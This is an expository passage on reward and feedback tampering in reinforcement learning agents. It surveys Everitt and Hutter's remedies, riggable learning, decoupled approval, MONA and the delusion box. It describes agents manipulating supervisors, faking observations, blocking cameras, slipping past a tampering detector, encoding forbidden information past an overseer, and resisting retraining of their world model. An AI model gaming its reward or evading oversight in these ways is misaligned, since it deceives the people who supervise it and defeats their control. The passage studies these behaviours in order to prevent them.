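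The distinction also appears in the 2021 paper's own analysis. One of its remedies removes the implemented reward function, leaving no function to tamper with. Everitt and Hutter still have to ask what the agent will do to the people who supply its data, and they state separate assumptions to answer this. The three-way division is therefore more useful for studying what an agent must know to tamper, since knowing how a program works is different from knowing how a person will respond.

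### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and Hutter call this remedy direct learning. (In 2019 they called it uninfluenceable reward modelling.) The standard agent treats the latest feedback as the definition of its task. A direct learning agent treats feedback as evidence about a task that was fixed before anyone said anything. It tries to maximise the expected sum of

R(S_t; Θ*),

where Θ* again stands for the intended parameters. The agent never sees Θ*, so it works with probabilities:

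1. The designer gives it a prior, which states how likely each possible Θ* is before any feedback arrives.
2. The designer also gives it a likelihood function, which states how probable each piece of feedback would be if a given Θ* were the true one.
3. When feedback arrives, the agent combines the two by Bayes' rule and gets new probabilities for Θ*.
4. It picks the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over the values of Θ* that it still thinks possible.

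In the example with the fool, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user wants rocks and 0.5 that the user wants diamonds. The expert always tells the truth, so when the expert says "diamonds", the probability of diamonds rises to 1. The fool would say "rocks" whatever the user wanted, so his answer is equally probable under both hypotheses and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The agent expects no reward from asking him and then gathering a rock, so it tries for diamonds.

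In the causal influence diagram, arrows run from Θ* to both the feedback and the rewards, but none runs from the feedback to the rewards. The feedback can therefore affect a reward only by changing what the agent later decides to do. Similarly, wiping a camera lens at noon helps an agent only by letting it see better in the afternoon. It follows that the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function (Claim 4).

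The claim needs three assumptions, adapted from those for current-RF optimisation. The feedback must affect the world only through the agent, and it must not carry information about how the world will develop. The reward must also not depend on the feedback. A shop would violate this last assumption if it asked an agent to raise its customer ratings and then used the same ratings to teach the agent what customers want.

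The likelihood function is the weak point of the design. An agent can't learn from experience how well a supervisor's remarks match the supervisor's intentions, because it never observes the intentions. The designer therefore has to specify the relationship in advance. Everitt and Hutter discuss a proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who assume that users are approximately rational, meaning that the better an action serves the user's goal, the more likely the user is to take it. The agent can then infer the goal from the action. This assumption may describe an undisturbed person fairly well, but people whom the agent has deceived or frightened may not behave this way.

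A small error in the likelihood function can do a lot of damage. Suppose the designer states that the expert and the fool are each right nine times out of ten. After the expert says "diamonds", the agent gives diamonds a probability of 0.9. After the fool says "rocks", the probability drops to 0.5. If the agent asks the fool again, gets the same answer and treats it as independent evidence, the probability drops to 0.1. Everitt and Hutter make the same point without numbers when they say that an agent that gives both advisers equal credibility may ask both and act on an average.

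This agent asks the fool for a different reason than the standard RL agent does. After hearing from the expert, it expects the fool to say "diamonds" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It asks him for confirmation, not because "rocks" would be easier to satisfy. It is gullible, whereas the standard RL agent knows exactly what the fool will say.

### The reward function that a safe policy would have produced

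The other remedy is to base the reward on what the supervisor would have said if the agent had behaved harmlessly. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write one itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been there if they had never switched the agent on, it can still write its own message, but that message provides no information about what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

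A counterfactual reward agent applies this to training. ("Counterfactual" here means concerning what would have happened under different circumstances.) The 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper gives the steps:

1. The designers choose a fixed policy, π_safe, which they trust not to manipulate anyone. They might train it in an isolated simulation to reasonable competence, below human level, and then stop.
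2. The agent acts in the real world and learns how its surroundings work, including how people give feedback.
3. It uses this knowledge to predict the feedback that would have arrived if π_safe had chosen all the actions.
4. An ordinary reward model turns the predicted feedback into a reward function.
5. The agent scores its own plans with that function, using the states that the plans would really bring about.

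In the gridworld with the two advisers, an agent following π_safe stays in the left half of the map, where it can meet only the expert. Even if the agent has explored the whole map and met both advisers, it works out that it would have heard only the expert's answer under π_safe, and scores its plans based on that answer. Visiting the fool no longer benefits the agent, because the visit cannot change what it would have heard under π_safe.

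According to Claim 5, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The claim relies on the same three assumptions as Claim 2, which is about agents that preserve their reward function.

This design avoids part of the difficulty with likelihood functions. The reward model can take the predicted feedback at face value because it comes from people whom nobody has manipulated. The agent must still predict that feedback, but it can learn by observation how people react to events, provided they would react the same way in the real and the imagined course of events. Everitt and Hutter warn that both designs may need a lot of computation.

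Either kind of agent may disregard a real correction. A direct learning agent does so if it judges the correction uninformative, and it may judge wrongly if its likelihood function is bad. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under π_safe. For example, suppose the real agent scratches the floor and the user tells it to stop. If π_safe would never have gone near the floor, the user does not make this complaint in the imagined history, so the agent may ignore it.

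To guard against this, Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its own learning process. It would then have no reason to stop people from changing how it learns. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function.

### The remaining incentive to gather information

The 2019 version claims that direct learning and counterfactual agents have no incentive to tamper with feedback. Claims 4 and 5 of the 2021 version qualify this by mentioning an incentive for information. The two versions are compatible because the 2019 definition of a tampering incentive excludes incentives for information. But the difference might not matter much to a user if the agent kept them from leaving in order to get answers.

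Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The example with the expert shows why an agent might benefit from getting the answer sooner. If nobody has told the agent whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, and the two are equally likely, it can gather rocks for an expected reward of 0.5 per action. If it knew the answer, it could expect 1 when the user wants rocks and 0.25 when the user wants diamonds, an average of 0.625. It therefore loses an average of 0.125 on each action it takes without knowing. The calculation doesn't weigh the user's discomfort against the benefit of an earlier answer.

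An agent with a correct likelihood function would avoid methods that produce false answers, since these would not help it. But it would have no such reason to avoid pressuring people into telling the truth, for example by interrogating them. Whether this is still feedback tampering depends on what counts as "inappropriate" influence. The data might be perfectly accurate, so a definition based only on accuracy would not count the interrogation as tampering.

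The incentive for information also has advantages. An agent that wants to learn from its user has a reason to keep the user able to teach it. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it can also prepare for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more cautious about side effects and plans that are hard to reverse.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his co-authors study the same problem without assuming that an intended reward function exists. They start from a learning process, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on the complete history of an agent's actions and observations. They then ask how far the agent's own policy determines those probabilities.

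A process is riggable if the agent can change the expected final reward function by changing its policy. This expectation is the sum of the possible reward functions, each multiplied by its probability. If the sum is the same under every policy, the process is unriggable. Uninfluenceability is a stricter condition. It requires that facts about the environment determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and that the agent's observations only help it learn those facts.

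Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier, so it yields a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor yields 1 if medicine is the goal. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on what the parents are likely to say.

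| The parents' answers | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Both will say banker or both doctor, with equal probability | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |

When the child knows both answers in advance, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. It will even give up reward to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the reward of 1 from asking the father. The child then loses reward by both the banker's standard and the doctor's, which are the only goals it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable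 process never does this if it follows the best policy for that process.

In the middle row, the child cannot expect a better answer from one parent than from the other. Yet when the parents disagree, the career still depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world makes one answer right. Another example shows how much harm this can do. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent wants that side to win. Before the toss, the agent may press a switch that will make it want the other side to win instead. White and black are equally likely to be the favoured side whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses it anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

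The researchers also tested the parents example in a four-by-three gridworld. The agent starts with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent stays undecided and values each career at half its reward. The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose fixed policy is to walk straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct and ran Q-learning 1,000 times in each setting.

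| The parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate of its reward | Its reward by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

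When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking either of them, because its goal changes only if it asks, even though it can already predict their answer. When the mother would say "banker", it makes an unnecessary trip to hear an answer it could have predicted. The counterfactual agent acts on the prediction. These results illustrate the theorems, but the comparison assumes that the mother is right, and the designers chose the fixed policy so that it would consult her.

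Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as "akin to" an incentive for feedback tampering, and both of Everitt and Hutter's remedies meet Armstrong and colleagues' definition of uninfluenceable. However, Everitt and Hutter separate the states that a reward function scores from the data from which the agent learns which function to use, and they assume that an intended function underlies the data. Armstrong and colleagues don't divide the history this way, and in their formalism the learning rule determines which reward is correct. This makes little difference to the agent, because an intended function that it never observes is another unknown fact about its environment.

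Whether the model includes Θ* matters more to the designers. Including it lets them say that the fool's answer is false, but they can detect that an agent steers its own learning without it, even if nobody knows what the right goal would have been. However, an uninfluenceable process can still teach the wrong thing. For example, a rule that always returned "rocks" would be uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a more practical drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. Even for a rule as simple as asking a parent, they must define "asking" and "parent".

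### Decoupled approval

These remedies require an agent that can calculate what Θ* probably is or what people would have said. Most deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, involves neither calculation. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that would work with ordinary training algorithms. Their motivating example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. It might gradually change the user into someone who gives high ratings or has simpler preferences.

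In decoupled approval, a supervisor rates how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences, so the agent can be short-sighted and choose whichever action it expects the supervisor to approve most. This alone does not remove the incentive to tamper, because an action that corrupts the feedback immediately can raise its own rating. At each step, the agent therefore draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the rating makes only the action it asked about more or less likely.

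For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to pick an apple, which has a true approval of 1, or kick the device that displays the ratings, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to any rating received at that step. If the agent gets a rating for the action it has just taken, apples average 1 and kicks average 10, so it learns to kick. If it instead draws one action to take and independently draws another to ask about, it kicks during half of all questions, whatever they are about. Questions about apples then average 1 + 5 = 6 and questions about kicks average 0 + 5 = 5. Kicking raises both averages by 5, so the true difference of 1 remains.

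In the general proof, the training update contains the corruption c multiplied by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes the queried action k more likely in state s. Since c depends on the action taken and not on k, the average of this product is the product of the averages. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the corruption cancels out on average.

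Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a three-dimensional simulation in which the distance between two blocks represents the number the agent receives as feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then stand on a sensor that unlocks a room with a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

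| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL, rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over the standard agent came before decoupling was added. The approval agents planned only one step ahead and did not seek out the blocks, but they threw blocks about when they came across them on the way to an apple. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, an algorithm that directly raises or lowers the probability of each action, tampering fell to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. That 6% is presumably mostly accidental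 collisions, which decoupled approval gives an agent no reason to avoid.

The researchers also tried to punish tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, added a penalty to the standard agent's reward and ended an episode whenever the detector's confidence was high enough. When tested on a standard agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cutoff.

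Most of these figures come from two training runs per agent. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20% over three runs, so its 78% is approximate. A more serious limitation for feedback tampering is that the experiment included no one the agent could persuade. The approval came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, and the agent could corrupt the network's ratings in transit but could not change how the network produced them.

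The proof has the same limitation, since it assumes that tampering raises or lowers all ratings equally. A flattered supervisor who becomes more generous about everything fits this assumption. If the flattery makes the supervisor approve of flattery in particular, the corruption depends on the question and no longer cancels out. The personal assistant that changes its user's preferences could easily cause this kind of corruption. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic forms of corruption.

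### What the agent has to know about other people

A standard RL agent that plans to visit the fool has to predict what he will say. It also has to know that his answer will determine its reward, which is a fact about its own learning rule. It doesn't need to know anything else about its hardware or code. Even with a perfect model of both, it would still visit him, so its failure is evaluative.

If the standard agent wrongly believed that the fool would say "diamonds", it would have no reason to ask him. It needs an accurate view of other people to manipulate its feedback, and the better it understands them, the more ways it has to do so.

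Understanding other people accurately protects the direct learning agent. It goes wrong when it trusts the fool, and a correct account of how he answers would prevent this. The failure comes from a false prediction about someone else's mind, so it is not a predictive failure in the sense introduced earlier, which requires a mistake about the agent's own implementation. The counterfactual agent depends even more on understanding others, because it has to predict how people would have reacted to things that never happened. It also has to know what π_safe would have done, but its designers can supply that policy in full.

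All this applies to agents that plan with explicit predictions. The networks in REALab learned by trial and error, and they became more likely to move a block because higher numbers had followed when they did. An agent can learn to tamper this way without representing the supervisor, the blocks or itself as such. Everitt and Hutter mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more likes. If this is true, and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content, these systems already tamper with their reward process by Everitt and Hutter's account. Such a system may only have learned which posts were followed by more likes.

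## An agent that can falsify what its reward function sees

In the gridworlds described so far, the reward program has direct access to the objects on the board. Everitt and Hutter also describe a board where the program receives only what the agent sees, which is four tiles to the agent's upper right. The program bases the reward on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The board has one diamond and one rock.

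Two special tiles change what the agent sees. Each visit to one of them adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and Hutter compare the fakes to pictures that the agent tapes over parts of its camera lens. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, but trying to add a fifth removes them all.

The table compares several plans, assuming that the goal area can fill the agent's whole view. The counts follow from the rules of the example.

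| Plan | Diamonds seen in the goal area (observed reward) | Diamonds really there (intended reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Add one fake diamond and look at the goal area | 1 | 0 |
| Push the diamond in and add a fake one beside it | 2 | 1 |
| Add four fake diamonds and look at the goal area | 4 | 0 |
| Try to add a fifth fake diamond | 0 | 0 |

A standard RL agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. Every visible tile then already shows a diamond, so pushing the real one into place would not raise the count.

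The agent can know that the goal area is empty and still place the pictures, because its objective is the number of diamonds in the camera's image. It does have to know how its camera behaves, including that a fifth picture would clear the lens and lose it everything. The failure is evaluative, like that of the agent that flips the weight for rocks.

### Why a picture over the lens counts

To describe this kind of tampering formally, Everitt and Hutter add a variable for the condition of the view. The observation at time t is

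O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t),

where S_t contains the features that matter for the task, such as the positions of the diamonds, and Θ^O_t contains everything else that affects how those features appear in the picture. The agent commits input tampering if it pushes Θ^O_t outside the range that the designers allowed for.

The definition refers to task-relevant features because a camera with a picture taped over it still accurately records what is in front of it. Comparing the image with the complete state of the room would reveal no error, since the picture is in the room too. But the picture changes how the image relates to the diamonds. Everitt and Hutter define this relation, somewhat loosely, by what would happen to the image if someone changed the feature. Putting a diamond in the goal area by hand adds a diamond to the image if the lens is clean, but makes no difference if four pictures cover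 it.

Another of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The GPS reading no longer depends on where the car is, even though nobody has covered or broken anything.

In the causal influence diagram, the path for input tampering is A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2. The agent's action changes the condition of the lens, which changes the next observation and so the reward. According to Claim 6, a standard RL agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input of its reward function. In this gridworld the agent has this goal, because four fake diamonds give more reward than one real one.

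Scoring the future with the present reward function removes the incentive to rewrite that function, but not the incentive to falsify its input. The present function counts the diamonds in a picture. If the agent applies it to the pictures it expects to receive after adding four fakes, the function still returns 4.

In the 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter explain why they do not propose applying the same idea one step earlier, by having the agent judge future states as they would look through its present, clean camera. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so designers can give the agent a copy to run on any image. The relation between the world and the image is far more complex and mostly outside the designers' control. They have no program to give the agent that would take a state of the world and return the image a clean camera would produce.

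### One camera or two

When an agent and its reward function use the same observations, falsifying them also deprives the agent of some information. In the diagram, the observation O_t affects later rewards through the agent's next action, A_t, because the agent chooses better actions when its observations are informative. This gives it a reason to keep them informative.

In the example, the loss hardly matters, because the agent only has to find the goal area and stay there. Suppose it also had to find a charger every evening, and the charger moved around. With pictures over all four tiles, it couldn't see the charger and would run out of power. It might then leave one tile uncovered and settle for three fake diamonds.

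If the reward program has its own camera on the wall, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going. Everitt and Hutter conclude that separate observations strengthen the incentive for input tampering. A designer may still have good reason to use a separate camera, since it could be harder for the agent to reach.

### Paying for the whole history

A picture of four diamonds looks the same whether the diamonds are real or fake, but the agent's past actions differ between the two cases. Everitt and Hutter's first remedy is therefore to let the reward function depend on the complete history of actions and observations instead of just the latest image. Its input would then include the agent's four visits to the tile with the fake diamonds.

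According to Claim 7, some history-based reward function avoids input tampering if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so the function can check at every step whether the agent has followed the policy and stop giving reward as soon as it departs. In the example, the function would reward an agent that moves up once, goes right and stays there, and would give no reward for any other behaviour.

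The proof is correct but has little practical use, because designers who can write down this reward function already know the solution and could program the agent to move up and to the right without reinforcement learning. Designers normally want the reward function to detect when a task is finished and the agent to find a good way of finishing it.

A less strict reward function might let the agent choose its own route but give no reward for any diamond that appeared in its view just after it visited the special tile. This would remove the reward for using the special tile, but the designers would have to anticipate that trick. An agent that found another way to alter its view would still receive the reward.

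The condition in Claim 7 can also fail. In a random or unknown environment, a policy can perform the task reliably only if the observations reveal something about the relevant features. A history-based function also offers no general protection against function tampering, because once the agent has replaced the function, the original no longer determines the reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest combining a history-based function with one of their remedies for function tampering.

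### Paying for beliefs about the world

Bill Hibbard's remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* starts from an observation about his own motives. One of them is his dogs' happiness, which he judges by his mental model of the world instead of what he can see at the moment. The dogs are out of sight, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. If he watches a film, he knows that it is make-believe and does not update his model of the real world from it.

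Hibbard proposes to build agents that judge their success in the same way. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the environment according to that model. He illustrates this with a small environment of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but not r, and its utility is 1 whenever it correctly names the value of r. It can also overwrite what it sees with any values.

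At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, the new value of s is true if exactly one of the previous values of r and v was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it is the opposite. The agent learns these rules during a training period and then starts to pursue its utility.

As long as the agent leaves its view alone, it can name r every time, because r equals the value of s it saw one step earlier. If it overwrote its view, it would have to work out the values from memory. Each step has a 1% chance of a reversal, which it would not notice, so its guesses would gradually get worse until they were right only about half the time. Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its view, because its utility depends on a fact about the world and it needs accurate observations to track that fact.

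For this to work, the utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent can tell that it has blinded itself only if its record includes the action that did so. Hibbard made this requirement explicit in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he argued that because the agent infers its model from the entire history of actions and observations, a utility function that uses the model must also be a function of that history.

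Hibbard's argument has several limits, most of which he points out himself. He gives examples but does not prove that any broad class of agents will behave this way. If the environment is fully predictable, an agent that has learned its rules gains nothing from further observations and has no reason to keep them accurate. The designers also have to define the utility before the agent has learned a model. In the example, they describe r as "the environment variable that is not observed", and this description has to match exactly one variable in the model the agent learns. For a practical goal, such as keeping a certain person healthy, the agent would have to find both the person and their health in its model. If it finds no match, it may fail or keep searching.

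Everitt and Hutter adapt the idea to reinforcement learning. An agent that plans with a model usually keeps a belief state, a summary of the parts of its history it needs to predict what comes next. They feed this belief state, B_t, into the reward function instead of the observation, so the reward is R(B_t; Θ). Observations still matter, but only because they keep the agent's beliefs accurate.

In the gridworld with the fake diamonds, such an agent remembers how the pictures got onto its lens. After four visits to the special tile, it would believe that the goal area is empty and would receive no reward. It pushes the diamond in because it would then believe that one diamond is there and receive a reward of 1.

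This changes what the agent would have to get wrong to tamper. A standard RL agent adds fake diamonds even though it understands its camera. A belief-based agent whose reward function reads its beliefs correctly would add them only if it misunderstood the camera, for example if it thought that visiting the tile put real diamonds in the goal area. A correct account of its own hardware would stop it, so by the test introduced at the start, its tampering would be a predictive failure.

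One objection to the remedy is that it requires the agent to have an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, in which case he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

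The reply is convincing for gross errors, which designers would notice early. It is weaker if a model is accurate about most things and wrong about one, because a planner may find and exploit that mistake. Everitt and Hutter mention that, in practice, policies trained inside a learned model of the world sometimes "cheat" the model by choosing actions that get high reward in it but do not work in reality. They expect this to be less dangerous than the other problems because it usually makes the agent ineffective. For example, an agent might wait beside an empty goal area for imaginary diamonds.

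### The predictive model as a new target

A reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input depends on how the agent encodes them. Suppose the agent's predictive model, which turns observations into beliefs, describes the diamond's position with two numbers, the probability that it is in the goal area and the probability that it is somewhere else. If the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is in the goal area, its belief state is (0.9, 0.1). The reward function returns the first number, 0.9.

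Suppose further training produces a model that lists the two numbers in the opposite order. The same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the reward drops to 0.1. The agent would now get more reward by pushing the diamond out again, although nothing on the board has changed. Belief-based rewards can therefore make an agent time-inconsistent, just as a changing reward function can.

The two designs for agents with a changing reward function also apply here. A TI-considering agent foresees that a different predictive model would lead its later self to act differently. According to Claim 8, it may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The path from its first action to the later reward is A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3, where Θ^PM_2 is the predictive model at the next step, and B_3 and R_3 are the later belief state and reward that the first agent's own model would produce.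 The agent could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to match, for instance by basing reward on the second number instead of the first.

Engineers also change a predictive model when they improve it, so an agent that wants to keep its present model may resist training that would give it a better understanding of the world.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its present model will go on producing its beliefs. According to Claim 9, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, in the same sense as the reward function in Claims 2 and 3. For Claim 9, the designers must also have the agent assume that its later selves will not use their predictive models as information about the world. (Whether an agent might want to corrupt its beliefs directly is a separate question, which comes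 up again with the delusion box.)

Claim 9 is not enough to show that the agent will do its task. The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can gain by getting into those states, which would be another form of gaming. A stable predictive model at least makes a correct interpretation possible, because the same belief state keeps the same meaning.

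The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. If engineers train the model to predict future observations, keeping track of the real diamond helps it do so only if some future observation could reveal where the diamond is. The gridworld meets this condition because the view is clear at the start and the agent can always clear it again by trying to add a fifth picture. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the diamond's position would no longer help to predict anything the agent could see.

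A belief state summarises the history, so it cannot contain more information than the history does. Designers could therefore use a history-based reward function to express any task that they can express with a belief-based one. The practical advantage of beliefs is that the agent has already worked out what its history implies about the diamonds, and the reward function can use the result. Everitt and Hutter say that experiments are needed to find out whether either kind of function is easier to design or train.

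### Blocking the camera in practice

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a different approach in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. The four-by-four board contains two boxes and has a hole in its bottom left corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera at the right end of the bottom row films the hole and ends the episode when a box falls in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole.

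The agent receives 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Pushing in a single box therefore yields less than 1, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes yields at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The researchers also defined an ideal reward, which the agent never sees. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box, so a second box cancels the first.

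This is a slightly impure case of input tampering. The program that rewards the agent for boxes counts them correctly but wrongly rewards the second one, and blocking the camera keeps the episode from ending. If we treat the camera and the program as a single reward function, which rewards boxes until the camera records one in the hole, blocking the camera does falsify its input. The agent has its own view of the board, so it loses no information by blocking the camera.

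MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow later. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base the score on what happens afterwards. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and MONA does not credit it with the later reward for the second box, so the agent has no reason to learn to block the camera unless the overseer approves of it.

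To simulate the overseer, the researchers computed the policy that is best under the ideal reward, which pushes in only one box, and used that policy's expected future reward in each state as the approval score. They added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the number of steps the agent looked ahead, from 1, which is MONA, to the full 50, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

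With accurate approval, the agent that looked one step ahead did not block the camera, while agents with longer horizons learned to do so. With noisier approval, short-sighted agents failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less than with very noisy approval.

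In another test, training started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behaviour and taught the network to push in one box, in about as many steps as training from scratch. This suggests that the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

The researchers also built a version with four partly transparent boxes, in which blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the further ahead the agent could look without learning to block the camera. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes, so they would have to guess and leave a safety margin.

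MONA cannot prevent tampering that raises the reward in a single step. If the special tile in Everitt and Hutter's gridworld were next to the goal area, visiting it could add a fake diamond and raise the reward immediately. A short-sighted agent would learn to visit the tile unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the gain. Farquhar and colleagues also use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, which it might do by misleading a human overseer about what an action will lead to. MONA therefore reduces the incentive for long tampering plans but leaves some incentive for feedback tampering.

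The simulated overseer was also unusually well informed, because the researchers computed its approval from the ideal reward. A real overseer has no such formula and might judge actions by their results. The researchers tested this in another task, in which a language model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. When approval for a summary depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from it, the trained model learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone.

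Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced the exact approval with learned approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained one simple classifier to recognise actions from the intended behaviour and another to recognise actions from the camera-blocking behaviour, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval score. The table compares his best reported run with figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

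| Training method | Episodes with camera-blocking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper, so longer training might have taught this agent to do the task or to block the camera.

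## The delusion box and wireheading: which kind of tampering are they?

In the gridworld with the fake diamonds, the agent can alter its view only by visiting certain tiles. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine an agent with complete control over what it observes. The agent gets this control from a delusion box, their term for any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its inputs.

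They divide the agent's world into an inner environment and the box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. At time t, the inner environment produces an observation o^e_t. The agent receives

o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t).

Here d is a program the agent chooses. Each action a_t combines a program for the box to run with an ordinary action, such as a move, for the inner environment. At first the box passes on every observation unchanged. The agent could instead choose a program that shows a room full of diamonds, whatever the inner environment sends.

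### Four agents with a box

Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI. Each maximises a utility that depends on its history of actions and observations. The agents differ only in what gives them utility and how heavily they weight later steps.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | A high reward | Replaces the reward with 1, the maximum |
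| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | A correct prediction of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that rules out many possible environments | Mostly leaves it alone |

For the reward-maximising agent, Ring and Orseau compare two expected rewards per step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a box, and let r be the reward it expects in a world with a box if it does not use it. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P × 1, because it gets the full reward whenever the box exists. If it does not, it expects at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, since even in a world without a box it cannot get more than 1. The box is certain to be the better choice when

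P > P × r + 1 − P,

which rearranges to P × (2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

| Expected reward without the box, r | The agent uses the box at the latest when P exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 |

The better the agent is doing at its task, the surer it must be before the argument applies. But even an agent that already earns 0.9 will give up its task for the last 0.1 once it is 91% sure.

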